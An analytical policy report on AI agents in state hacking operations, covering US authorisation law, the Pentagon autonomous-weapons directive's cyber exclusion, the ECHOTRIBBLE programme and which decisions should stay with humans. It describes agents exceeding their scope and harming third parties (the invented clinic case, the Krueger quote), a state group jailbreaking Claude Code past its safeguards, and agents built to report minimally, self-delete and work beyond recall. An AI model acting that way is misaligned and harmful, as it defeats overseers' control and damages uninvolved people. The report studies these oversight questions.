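# State Hacking by AI Agents: Human Approval, Accountability and Oversight

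## How states approve hacking operations and what AI agents change

In state hacking, a government's soldiers or intelligence officers enter or disrupt foreign computers without the owner's consent. Officials usually call this a cyber operation. Many states run such operations under rules that are partly secret and differ by country, but the rules tend to be based on the assumption that a named official approves a particular target and trained people then act on it. In 2025 and 2026, states began to give parts of the work to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own tools. Lawyers and officers disagree about whether the old rules are still adequate when an agent acts.

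Cyber operations are either surveillance operations or effects operations. A surveillance operation secretly collects information. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, in which Chinese intelligence officers spent months inside federal networks copying the security clearance files of millions of people. An effects operation manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or data. Stuxnet, the program that disrupted Iran's nuclear work, is the famous example. A more recent operation helped briefly cut the power in Caracas as US forces entered Venezuela.

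*The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a spy needs to succeed only once, at any time, whereas a commander in battle needs a predictable result at a set time, and often again the next day. Inside a network, though, spying and attack look much alike, because an operator who has broken into a server to read it can often wipe it too. For this reason, *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (Watford, 2024) argues that the American division of operations into military activity and intelligence collection is out of date. The division matters because it determines who may authorise an operation and who is told about it afterwards.

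### One operation, from objective to report

Suppose a foreign hacking group has been breaking into power companies and controls the hacked computers from one rented server. A senior commander, or a civilian official above the commander, sets the objective of stopping the group from using those computers, but does not yet specify which computer to target.

Intelligence analysts find the server by tracing the group's traffic, check that the group really uses it and try to learn who else does. Planners and technical staff propose a way in and a way of disabling the server, and they ask other agencies whether anyone is already collecting intelligence from it and would lose that source if it were disabled. The results go into an operations package, the file that the approving official will see, which covers the target, method, expected effects, risks and limits. A good package describes all of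 these in detail, including the server's address and what the team will do if the planned way in doesn't work.

A government lawyer then reads the package and advises on whether the state has legal authority for the operation, whether it may lawfully hit the target, what might happen to civilians, and whether the route crosses the networks of a country with no part in the dispute. The approving official may then sign, refuse, add conditions or refer the package to a more senior official. The signed decision is the authorisation, and the targets, methods, effects and period that it covers are the operation's scope.

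Operators carry out the operation, usually in a team whose leader can halt it. No package covers everything, so they improvise when a password has changed or a machine they expected is missing. If improvising would take them outside the scope, they are supposed to stop and ask. Human approval therefore does not cover every action, and operators make most of the small decisions themselves, even where no AI is involved. After the operation, they report what they did and whether the server is down. Their superiors pass a summary upwards, and some of it reaches a legislature or another oversight body.

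In the United States, the military version of this procedure rests on section 394 of title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that deals with the armed forces. The section, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, directs the Secretary of Defense to prepare for military operations in cyberspace and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them in defence of the country and its allies. It covers operations short of open hostilities. A secret operation counts as a clandestine military one only if the President or the Secretary has authorised it and it serves a listed purpose, such as an approved military plan or defence against attacks on American networks. Congress classed these operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the stricter rules for covert action.

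The President does not have to sign each package. National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a classified memorandum from 2018, allows the President to delegate the approval of defined kinds of operation to the Secretary of Defense, and the Secretary can pass that authority down to a commander.

Congress mostly hears about military hacking operations afterwards. The Secretary briefs the defence committees every quarter on the previous quarter's operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, intelligence agencies must generally notify Congress before each separate activity, while the military generally does so once an operation has begun. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §395* reproduces a neighbouring provision that also requires prompt notice of riskier operations, such as those with a medium or high chance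 of collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection.

Section 394 sets out who authorises operations and who informs Congress, but it contains nothing about the operator. Congress enacted it in 2015 and expanded it in 2018, when drafters could assume that operators were human.

### What an AI agent decides for itself

A typical agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more of it. Software around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffolding, supplies a goal and a set of tools, such as a network scanner, a command line and a library of attack code. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times with no person involved. Saying that an agent "decides" something means only that the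 model's output, rather than a person's instruction, determined which command ran next.

In a cyber operation, that output determines many of the details. An agent whose goal is to disable a certain server might scan a network, find forty machines and pick an old print server because its software looks poorly maintained. It tries a known flaw there and fails. It then combines two lesser flaws, one that exposes a file of passwords and another that lets an ordinary user become an administrator. Once inside, it finds a saved login for a different company's network and follows it. No planner decided in advance which machine to enter, which flaws to use or where to go next.

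Computer worms also spread without supervision, but the author of an ordinary worm writes out in advance what it will try, so an analyst who has the code can list the possibilities. Reading an agent's code doesn't provide such a list, because the agent's actions depend on how the model responds to whatever it encounters. Agents can also make these choices far from their operators. *When AI Runs the Operations* describes "agentic implants", small models that sit on a compromised machine and make tactical decisions there without outside guidance. Citing Google's threat researchers, it says early versions of such malware are already in circulation.

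The same article reports that, in tests by the security firm Irregular, leading models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until the middle of 2025 and reached 60 percent by late autumn. By the summer of 2026, news reports described agents breaking into real organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, although no one had told them to attack anything.

Military writers distinguish three levels of human control over such systems. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without approval or supervision. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, told reporters that the command is testing different levels of oversight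 and "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). That promise would still allow one person to watch forty agents on one screen, since that person would be on the loop.

Both kinds of control also need a working connection. An agent that has crossed into an air-gapped system, one with no link to outside networks, cannot ask for permission, and a supervisor cannot recall it. People can control what it does there only through decisions they make before it enters.

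### Confirmed use, tests and plans

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported the clearest case of a state using agents against foreign targets. It said that a group it assessed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets around the world. According to Just Security's summary of the report, the group jailbroke the agent (bypassed the safeguards that should have made it refuse) and built its own scaffolding to automate 80 to 90 percent of the operation. Just Security calls it the first known large campaign that an AI system, rather than human operators, mainly planned and executed.

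The attribution to China is Anthropic's assessment. The percentage measures the share of the work and is little guide to who made the important decisions. If people picked the thirty targets and chose what to steal, they kept the decisions that an authorisation normally covers, however little of the hands-on work they did. The campaign is good evidence that agents can carry out most of an intrusion, but much weaker evidence about how a government approves one, since nobody outside knows what approval package, if any, lay behind it.

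Confirmed American use is defensive. Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's share of cyber operations, set up a unit called Task Force Lexington in April 2026. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, revealed the unit in August. The task force then had eight to ten members and had trained agents to copy human workflows in about 45 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*. The agents fill named jobs such as data engineer, host analyst and exploitation analyst, and some play the attacker in exercises against the Army's own defences. Eubank said 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" search the Defense Department's network each day, but his wording leaves it unclear how many of them consist of agents. The command has chosen not to use the big commercial models, partly because of their cost.

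*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents. The agents first work in a sandbox, a sealed-off practice network. People check their work, retrain them, and over time let them into the Army's part of the real network. Eubank said that the command treats each agent "just like a human operator", a beginner whose narrow permissions widen as it learns, and that so far none had strayed. This is the closest thing to a public account of how a military command supervises working agents, but it concerns machines the Army owns. An agent's mistake there damages the Army's own systems rather than those of a foreign company or government, and the command does not need the kind of authorisation that a package seeks.

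Cyber Command's own AI work is somewhere between planning and testing. Novotny described pilots of commercial models and infrastructure that lets operators swap one model for another. The command asked for $5 million for AI in fiscal year 2026, out of a $1.3 billion research and development plan, DefenseScoop reported. For 2027 it requested $138 million, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026), which quotes the budget documents. The command expects to need $124 million in 2028 and around $50 million in each of the following two years.

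The purposes listed in the budget include "AI enabled target development", automated planning, a shorter targeting cycle and frameworks for agents. In the chain above, analysts do the target development and produce the file. AI could therefore shape what the approving official reads as well as what happens after the official signs. An official who relies on a package to limit an agent may be relying on another AI system's account of the target.

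The most explicit plans for attack are in ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme for agents that find and disable targets in networks. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, revealed the programme in October, using documents obtained by the news site The Intercept. A question-and-answer paper for prospective contractors describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions and explains that neutralising a target could mean disabling it permanently or temporarily, or deleting the threat from it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, the agents would move between devices like a worm, copy themselves across operating systems, report back as little as possible and destroy themselves when finished.

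Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a public event page on which the Army's partner organisation says the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in air-gapped systems. Slides from a June event for companies give an example in which the software starts from one laptop, looks for neighbouring devices and builds a tailored version of itself for each one, in this case an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. The organisers received 65 written proposals and on 8 October picked one from a company they have not named. A contract was still to follow.

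The slides planned a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. To meet that date, work would have had to begin in May, before the event and long before the choice of a company, so the prototype is probably late. ECHOTRIBBLE is evidence of what the Army wants to buy, but not evidence that an American agent has attacked anyone.

Official statements sometimes blur that line. The Pentagon's head of cyber policy, Sutton (2026), told a House committee in April that "we are witnessing the advent of AI-enabled cyber effects", but did not make clear whose effects these were or how much of the work AI had done. The phrase could cover a planner who uses a chatbot to draft a package. The White House stated its intentions more clearly in its March cyber strategy, where it pledged to promote AI agents for network defence and disruption.

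### An argument in four premises

The case that agents break the existing rules goes as follows.

1. The rules presuppose a person who picks the target and carries out the operation.
2. An agent makes choices that no person specified.
3. People cannot check those choices at the speed at which the agent makes them.
4. Records and later review cannot make up for the missing check.

If all four hold, nobody will have decided what happened after an official signed the package, even if the official acted in good faith and every formality was in order.

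The rules assume a human operator more in practice than in their text. An operation by an AI agent could satisfy section 394 if the right senior official approved it and a briefing followed at the end of the quarter. Between the approval and the briefing, however, a person is expected to notice when the operation reaches the edge of its scope, and to stop.

Agents clearly make choices that nobody specified, since armies want them for that purpose. Human operators do too, so this matters only if the two differ in some other way. The summary of an Intercept article in Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) gives one possible difference, suggested by William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He holds that public AI models lack the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise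 a bad idea. It is doubtful that they lack the knowledge, because a current model can tell a hospital's login page from a hacker's. It is less certain that a model will act on the difference when reaching its goal requires getting past the hospital's login page. Another difference is that only the soldier can face a court martial.

The argument has most support on speed. Bahrami and colleagues describe how human capacity has limited cyber operations for thirty years: how fast analysts develop targets, how fast operators produce working attacks, and how many campaigns one team can sustain. Those limits frustrated commanders, but they also kept decisions slow enough for a lawyer and a senior officer to follow. Eubank, whose command keeps all responsibility for risk with humans for now, calls the balance a "delicate dance" because agents move so much faster than people. Still, people do not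 need to check every scan. If only a few choices matter, such as entering the network of an uninvolved company, an agent could wait for a person's approval at those points and run freely between them. Waiting would slow the operation, and it is not possible in an air-gapped system.

The premise about records is the hardest to judge in advance. Like an inquiry into a human mistake, a full log could show afterwards which course an agent took, but it would not undo the harm. So the premise has to mean something stronger, for instance that the log will be missing, unreadable, or available too late to stop the next hundred operations from taking the same course. A missing log is quite likely if the agent is built to report little and delete itself.

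Just Security recommends requiring executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment for high-risk operations with very capable agents, as is done for covert action. This would make a senior official think before an agent is deployed, but that official would know no more than a lower-ranking officer about where the agent will go.

### The clinic case

An invented case shows where the premises matter in practice. The command again targets the hacking group's rented server, but this time it gives the job to an agent. The package names that one server and allows the command to disable it within a week. It neither permits nor forbids using other people's machines to reach it. The lawyer finds the target lawful, and the official signs the package.

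The agent discovers that the server accepts connections from only a few addresses. One belongs to a hosting company in a third country, whose only link with the group is that the group rents space on its computers. The company's management software has an unpatched flaw. The agent uses it to break in, reaches the server from there and disables it well within the week. On the way, it changes a setting on a machine that several customers share, and the machine fails. One of those customers is a clinic, whose appointments and patient records stay offline until the next day. The operator who supervises the agent sees the server go down and, a few minutes later, reads a line in the status feed about an intermediate host.

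This invented scenario is plausible. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, raised a similar possibility about ECHOTRIBBLE. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, he said an agent might pass through an American water utility because the adversary had staged equipment there, and take the utility down too. A human team could have done the same damage to the clinic, but one of its members would have had to see that the hosting company's system belonged to someone else in another country and choose to go on without asking.

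Novotny argues that existing military rules already address such worries. Axios quotes the general as saying that a command that trains a model to hack a whole country knows "going in about hospitals, schools and so on". That knowledge may well protect a hospital with its own network in the country under attack. But the clinic has no network of its own, and to anyone scanning from outside it is one of many customers on a rented machine. That machine is in a country where nobody had planned to operate and nobody had drawn up a list of hospitals and schools.

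## Why the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive leaves out cyber capabilities

Since 2012, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 has set out how the armed forces may design, test and approve weapons that choose their own targets. The directive expressly excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover the agent in the clinic case. An autonomous missile must therefore pass tests and reviews that the directive does not require of an autonomous hacking program, even if both would disable the same piece of equipment.

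### What the directive requires

The latest public version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A missile that flies to a target picked by a person is only semi-autonomous, even if that target is a particular group, such as one formation of tanks. A weapon that finds and attacks any tank of a given model counts as autonomous, because the person has picked only a type of target.

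Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not require a human in the loop to approve each strike, though people often read it that way. It defines an autonomous weapon as a machine that fires without further approval, and it provides a procedure for approving such machines. The human judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides whether, where and for how long to use the weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version to reporters, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

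The department has not explained which levels of judgment are appropriate. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. It also differs from "meaningful human control", the standard that many campaigners prefer. A House bill from July 2026 would go further than the directive. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would make any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous weapon subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", even this bill would accept oversight in place of approval.

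The directive requires testers to try the weapon under realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning actions its designers did not plan. The weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show what it is doing and give a trained operator a clear way to switch it off. After any software change, testers must check that the critical safety features still work.

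Most autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. These officials must verify, among other things, that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for risks to anything other than the target. A weapon needs approval again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

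The directive exempts some weapons from the senior reviews but still requires them to meet its design and testing rules. The exempt weapons include certain defensive weapons that a person supervises, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (force without physical impact) to equipment.

### How the exclusion changed between 2012 and 2023

The first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and the 2023 version excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

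"Capabilities" is a broader word than "systems", since it can cover a single piece of code or a means of access as well as a finished product. The 2023 text also drops the words about purpose. Under the 2012 text, a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not cover a program used for something other than a cyberspace operation, such as aiming a gun. That argument is harder to make now, though the 2023 glossary does not define a cyberspace capability. The change was probably not meant to be substantive, because Horowitz told reporters that the update left the old exclusion as it was.

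The directive's 2023 list of exclusions has one line for cyber capabilities and another for systems that are not weapons. The drafters would not have needed the cyber line if they had believed that no cyber capability could be a weapon, so they seem to have accepted that some could be.

### The reason officials gave

Horowitz gave the official reason for the exclusion in January 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. He said "a number of different policies" already governed how the department develops, deploys and uses cyber systems, and that the department did not believe a cyber requirement in this directive "was necessary at this time".

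Horowitz did not name those policies. One was presumably the 2018 presidential memorandum on who approves cyber operations, and others may be secret. But the best-known cyber rules cover who approves an operation and who is told about it afterwards. The directive deals mainly with the weapon itself, and requires senior officials to check that it works as intended before anyone uses it. Rules about who approves an operation do not require anyone to test the program that carries it out, so Horowitz's answer is adequate only if some other policy does.

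His answer also explains only why the department kept the exclusion, not why the drafters wrote it in 2012. Their reasons are a matter of inference. The directive's terms, such as engagements, munitions and geographic areas, come from physical combat and don't easily fit a program that can cross a dozen countries in a second. Automatic defensive software was already common in 2012, and sending every automatic filter to three senior officials would have been unworkable. Secrecy may also have been a reason, since the directive is public and most cyber operations were not.

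### What the exclusion removes

Because of the exclusion, none of the directive's requirements apply to cyber agents. Two broader policies contain weaker versions of some of these requirements. One is a set of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The other is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies.

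| Duty under the 2023 directive | What the 2020 principles and NSPM-11 require of a cyber agent |
|---|---|
| A design that allows appropriate levels of human judgment over force | Staff must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care"; no matching design rule |
| Realistic tests, including for unplanned behaviour | Testing in general terms |
| Staying within the intended time and area, or else stopping or asking | Nothing specific; the scope of each authorisation has to do this work |
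| Clear controls and a way to switch the system off | An ability to monitor, correct and deactivate the system |
| Approval by three senior officials before development and again before use | Nothing equivalent |
| A new senior review after substantial changes | Nothing equivalent |
| Certified training for operators | General AI training for relevant staff |

Other directives also govern legal review, so a cyber agent may still need one despite the exclusion. The law of war still binds American forces in armed conflict, whatever tool they use. Cyber units must also follow rules of engagement, the military's own orders on when and how to use force. These rules forbid a commander to attack a hospital, but they do not specify how to find out beforehand whether an agent would attack one.

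General AI policy is less settled. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to Liang, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, so it is unclear how far the 2020 principles still apply. NSPM-11 is newer and has no cyber exception. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The ECHOTRIBBLE agents would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, because the Army wants them to report as little as possible and to work inside air-gapped networks. However, the memorandum gives no outsider a right to enforce it.

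### A radar and a drone

Suppose the Air Force wants to blind an air-defence radar. It could send a missile that searches an area by itself and dives on any radar it finds. It could send an unmanned aircraft that picks out radars by itself and jams them. Or it could release an agent into the air-defence network to find the radar's controller and shut it down.

The missile needs both senior reviews, but the jammer can skip them because it applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of such force. The directive still requires the Air Force to test the jammer and design it to allow for human judgment, while it sets no requirements for the cyber agent.

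The missile might kill the radar's crew, which is a good reason to review it more strictly than the jammer or the agent, but doesn't explain why the jammer needs tests and the agent does not. Those two are also hard to distinguish. A program that enters the radar through its own antenna is partly a radio attack and partly a hack, and the unit that builds it has an incentive to call it a cyber capability.

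An agent that steers a drone is harder to classify. If the drone is American and armed, and the agent is the software that flies it and picks its targets, the directive should apply, because the drone and its software together form a weapon system. If the cyber exclusion covered such software, it would exempt almost every modern weapon. If the drone is unarmed, a separate exception for unarmed platforms covers it.

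The difficult case is an agent that breaks into an enemy's armed drone and fires its missile at the enemy's own troops. The break-in clearly uses a cyber capability, but the strike is lethal force aimed by a machine. A lawyer could have argued that the directive's 2012 wording covered the strike because firing a missile is not a cyberspace operation. Under the 2023 wording, the agent is still a cyberspace capability whatever it does next, so the directive probably does not apply to it. If the agent instead took over an unarmed drone and flew it into a crowd, the exceptions for cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms would both apply.

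### The update ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered Hegseth to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and be consistent with the rest of the memorandum. The order to update the directive does not mention cyber capabilities. The memorandum's requirements cover all AI, which is a reason to bring agents under the directive, but it also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which is a reason to leave them out.

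As of early December, three months after the deadline, there was no sign of a public text. The department may have missed the date, or it may have finished a version without releasing it, so it is unknown whether the exclusion survives. Work on autonomous weapons has continued. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance for setting up a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

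A week after Trump's order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with six questions. The senator worried that a rushed update would weaken testing and human judgment, and wanted answers by 26 June. The questions were about:

- how the new version would prevent friendly fire;
- whether adversaries might exploit accidents to cost the United States its access to foreign bases;
- how the department weighs speed against the risk of enemy manipulation;
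- what protects civilians in host countries;
- whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory or passing through it;
- who works on preventing and responding to civilian harm.

None of the questions mentions cyber operations. The one about allies applies well to them, though, because an agent could pass through servers in several allied countries in one night.

### What the Senate proposals would cover

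The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into its draft of the annual defence bill, which it approved by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Liang reports that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. Operators would need ways to supervise and stop a weapon, and the military would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The department would also collect data on failures and near misses. The committee still wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

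Most of this text follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill narrows the cyber exclusion by exempting cyberspace capabilities only if they are "reasonably judged to be non-lethal in nature". The committee may not have kept those words, but if it did, a cyber agent that could kill would need the same tests and reviews as other autonomous weapons.

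That test works better for a tool with one known effect than for an agent, whose danger depends on where it goes. A program that can shut down a rented server might also be able to shut down the pumps in an intensive care ward. In the clinic case, an official who read the package could reasonably have judged the agent non-lethal, since the only target was a hacking group's server. The bill does not specify who makes this judgment or whether anyone must revisit it once the agent is running. It also exempts systems that are not weapons, probably including agents built only for surveillance.

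The July House bill has a similar limit. It deals with intentionally lethal use, so it would not cover an agent that killed by accident. But for five years it would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. If that rule applied to cyber targets, it would help an official whose operations package relies on another AI system's analysis.

The Senate defence bill failed a procedural vote on 14 July, by 50 votes to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House committee's less detailed version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the choices to the department.

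### Whether to end the exclusion or write separate rules

The simplest reform would be to delete the exclusion. The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to produce agents that would find targets and disable them without further intervention, and these already fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The department has officials and testers who know how to run the reviews. Irregular's later tests suggest that AI agents could do little serious hacking in January 2023, when Horowitz said a cyber requirement was unnecessary "at this time".

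But deleting the cyber exclusion would change less than it seems to. An agent that only copies files is not a weapon system, so the directive still wouldn't cover surveillance operations. Many effects operations might still be exempt from the senior reviews because they apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. That would depend on how lawyers read a separate directive on non-lethal weapons. Horowitz told reporters that the directive also doesn't cover early research and field experiments. ECHOTRIBBLE may still be at that stage. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, even apart from its exclusion of cyber capabilities.

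Some of the directive's terms would also need rewriting. It is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. In the clinic case, the agent broke into a hosting company's software and changed a setting, and it is doubtful that either act was a use of force. The rule on new reviews would also be hard to apply to ECHOTRIBBLE. Its software would build a new version of itself for each device it encountered, so officials would have to review it constantly or decide that the differences were not substantial. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. That may be enough for missiles and drones, but agents would need larger changes.

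Separate cyber rules could avoid these difficulties. They could cover surveillance and base the level of review on which networks an agent can reach. But nobody has to write or publish such rules. The department was already relying on unnamed cyber policies in 2023, and Horowitz did not indicate in his answer that any of them requires tests of how an agent behaves in an unfamiliar network.

Separate rules would be better, but until they exist, deleting the exclusion would help. The directive's design and testing duties would then apply even to agents that skip the senior reviews. The most useful of these is the duty to stay within the commander's limits or else stop or ask. An agent in an air-gapped network can't ask, but it can still stop. If the command had limited the agent in the clinic case to the group's own server, the agent would have had to stop at the hosting company's software.

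## Which decisions must stay with a human

An agent that stops to ask for permission is useful only if its commanders have settled which decisions need human approval. An agent that must ask about every step can work no faster than the people who answer it. But if it never has to ask, the official who signed the operations package has approved only a result and left every other decision to the software.

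People disagree about which decisions must stay with a human partly because a person can approve a goal, a target or an action. In the clinic case, the official approved a goal (stopping the hacking group) and a target (its rented server), but the harm came from separate actions, such as breaking into the hosting company's software. ECHOTRIBBLE could divide the work in the same way. Markovic (2026), in *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, reports that operators could give the agents "initial triggers" that set what and where to attack, and the agents would then work out how to get there. Stanciuc reports a warning about the same programme: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?"

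### Nine decisions in one operation

| Decision | Why a person should make it | Why an agent could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | An official has to answer for the political cost of the operation. | An agent that watches many networks may notice a threat before any official does. |
| Target | If the target is wrong, every later step is wrong too. | A hacking group can move to a new server faster than staff can revise a package. |
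| Way in | The route may cross a country with no part in the dispute. | Nobody knows which routes are open until the operation has begun. |
| Choice of flaw | Using a secret flaw may reveal it and spoil other operations. | The choice is mostly technical, and an agent may try hundreds of flaws. |
| Moving to another machine | The next machine may do a very different job, such as running medical equipment. | Inside one approved network, most moves are routine. |
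| Crossing into a third party's system | The owner has done nothing to justify the intrusion, and the owner's government may treat it as hostile. | Hackers often work through other people's machines, and the route may close while the agent waits. |
| Causing the effect | The damage may be permanent, and the timing may matter for diplomacy. | Defenders may find and remove the agent while it waits. |
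| Staying or leaving | A long stay produces more intelligence but can look like preparation for an attack. | The agent may detect signs of discovery first. |
| Stopping | A person may know of a ceasefire that the agent knows nothing about. | The agent can stop at once, even without a connection. |

Speed is the usual argument for delegating decisions to agents. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point add another in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), citing research that suggests an AI system does not always need a human in the loop to respect the law of war. Agents may even avoid errors that people make when stressed or exhausted. However, the article also points out that the law's main principles, such as attacking only military targets, rely on human reasoning.

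Dotterrer and colleagues also list judgments that no current benchmark measures, including when to expose a tool and whether a result is worth the risk that the victim will identify the attacker. Choosing which flaw to exploit is therefore only partly a technical decision. A command could list in advance the flaws that an agent may use freely and require it to ask before using a secret one.

Even if a person chooses the target, the agent may attack others. Biddle quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, as saying that AI systems have been seen to "knowingly attack systems that were not intended targets". A command that requires a person to choose the target therefore also needs software that blocks the agent's traffic to other addresses.

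Whether a decision must stay with a human should probably depend on how often it comes up and whether it can be undone. A person should choose the objective and the target, and should approve any entry into a third party's system and the operation's intended effect. These decisions come up only a few times in an operation, and mistakes in them are hard to reverse. The agent can choose which ordinary flaws to exploit and how to move around inside the approved network, where it makes hundreds of choices and most failures only waste time. The agent could also take the cautious option of leaving early or stopping without asking, but it would need permission to stay past the agreed date or to start again, which are riskier.

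### What meaningful human control requires

Scholars define "meaningful human control", the standard campaigners prefer, in several ways. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to state hacking and summarises three earlier accounts. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system is under such control if it responds to the relevant human reasons and if people can trace its results to someone who understood what it could do. Roff and Moyes want deliberate human judgment about each engagement. Ekelhof observes that in real targeting many people share control at different stages, so it doesn't rest only with the person who fires the weapon.

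These accounts differ on whether control before an operation is enough. Under Roff and Moyes' test, someone would probably have had to consider the hosting company separately. On Ekelhof's account, the earlier work of the analysts, the lawyer and the official also counts as control. That work achieved little in the clinic case, because none of them knew the agent would go through the hosting company.

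Nayak and colleagues turn the idea into a score. They rate from 0 to 1 how well a state understands its system, can predict its actions, can override it, has time to intervene, and can audit it afterwards. The total is

0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit.

Stuxnet scores 0.44, and Volt Typhoon, a campaign that kept hidden access to American infrastructure for years, scores 0.66. The pass mark rises with *p*, the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian. With the paper's settings, it equals 0.7*p* + 0.28. If that target is certain to be civilian (*p* = 1), the pass mark is 0.98, which none of the systems in the study reaches.

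An agent inside an air-gapped network would get 0 for override, which would limit its total to 0.70, so it would fail whenever *p* was above 0.6. The paper describes its weights as illustrative, and no court has adopted the pass mark. The paper also requires a separate check of each rating, because a good total can hide a very poor override rating. That check is more useful than the total, since better records afterwards don't help a supervisor who cannot stop the agent.

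The person in control needs information, time, authority and a way to stop the agent. In the clinic case, the supervisor would have needed to know who owned the intermediate machine and to have enough time to find out who else used it. The supervisor would also have needed the right to refuse and a working connection to the agent.

The score leaves out authority, which can be weak even when formally granted. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the "Human-in-the-Loop" Luxury in Modern Defense*, columnist Joey Gagnard argues that if the military punishes a commander who ignored an AI system's advice and was then defeated, later commanders will follow such advice blindly. An operator who expects blame for every delay has a similar reason to approve whatever an agent requests.

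### Where the proposals draw the line

In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue that designers should prevent an agent from copying data out or carrying out malicious operations without explicit authorisation from a human overseer. They are writing about penetration testing, in which testers break into systems to find weaknesses. If a state applied this rule, a human would have to authorise the effect, as well as the theft of files in a surveillance operation. But the agent might not need authorisation to enter the hosting company's systems if it took nothing and intended no damage there.

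Happe and colleagues call a human in the loop "a safety measure, not a security one". It helps a well-meaning operator avoid accidents, but a malicious operator can approve the attack. Likewise, requiring a government official to approve every step will not prevent an unlawful operation which that official wants.

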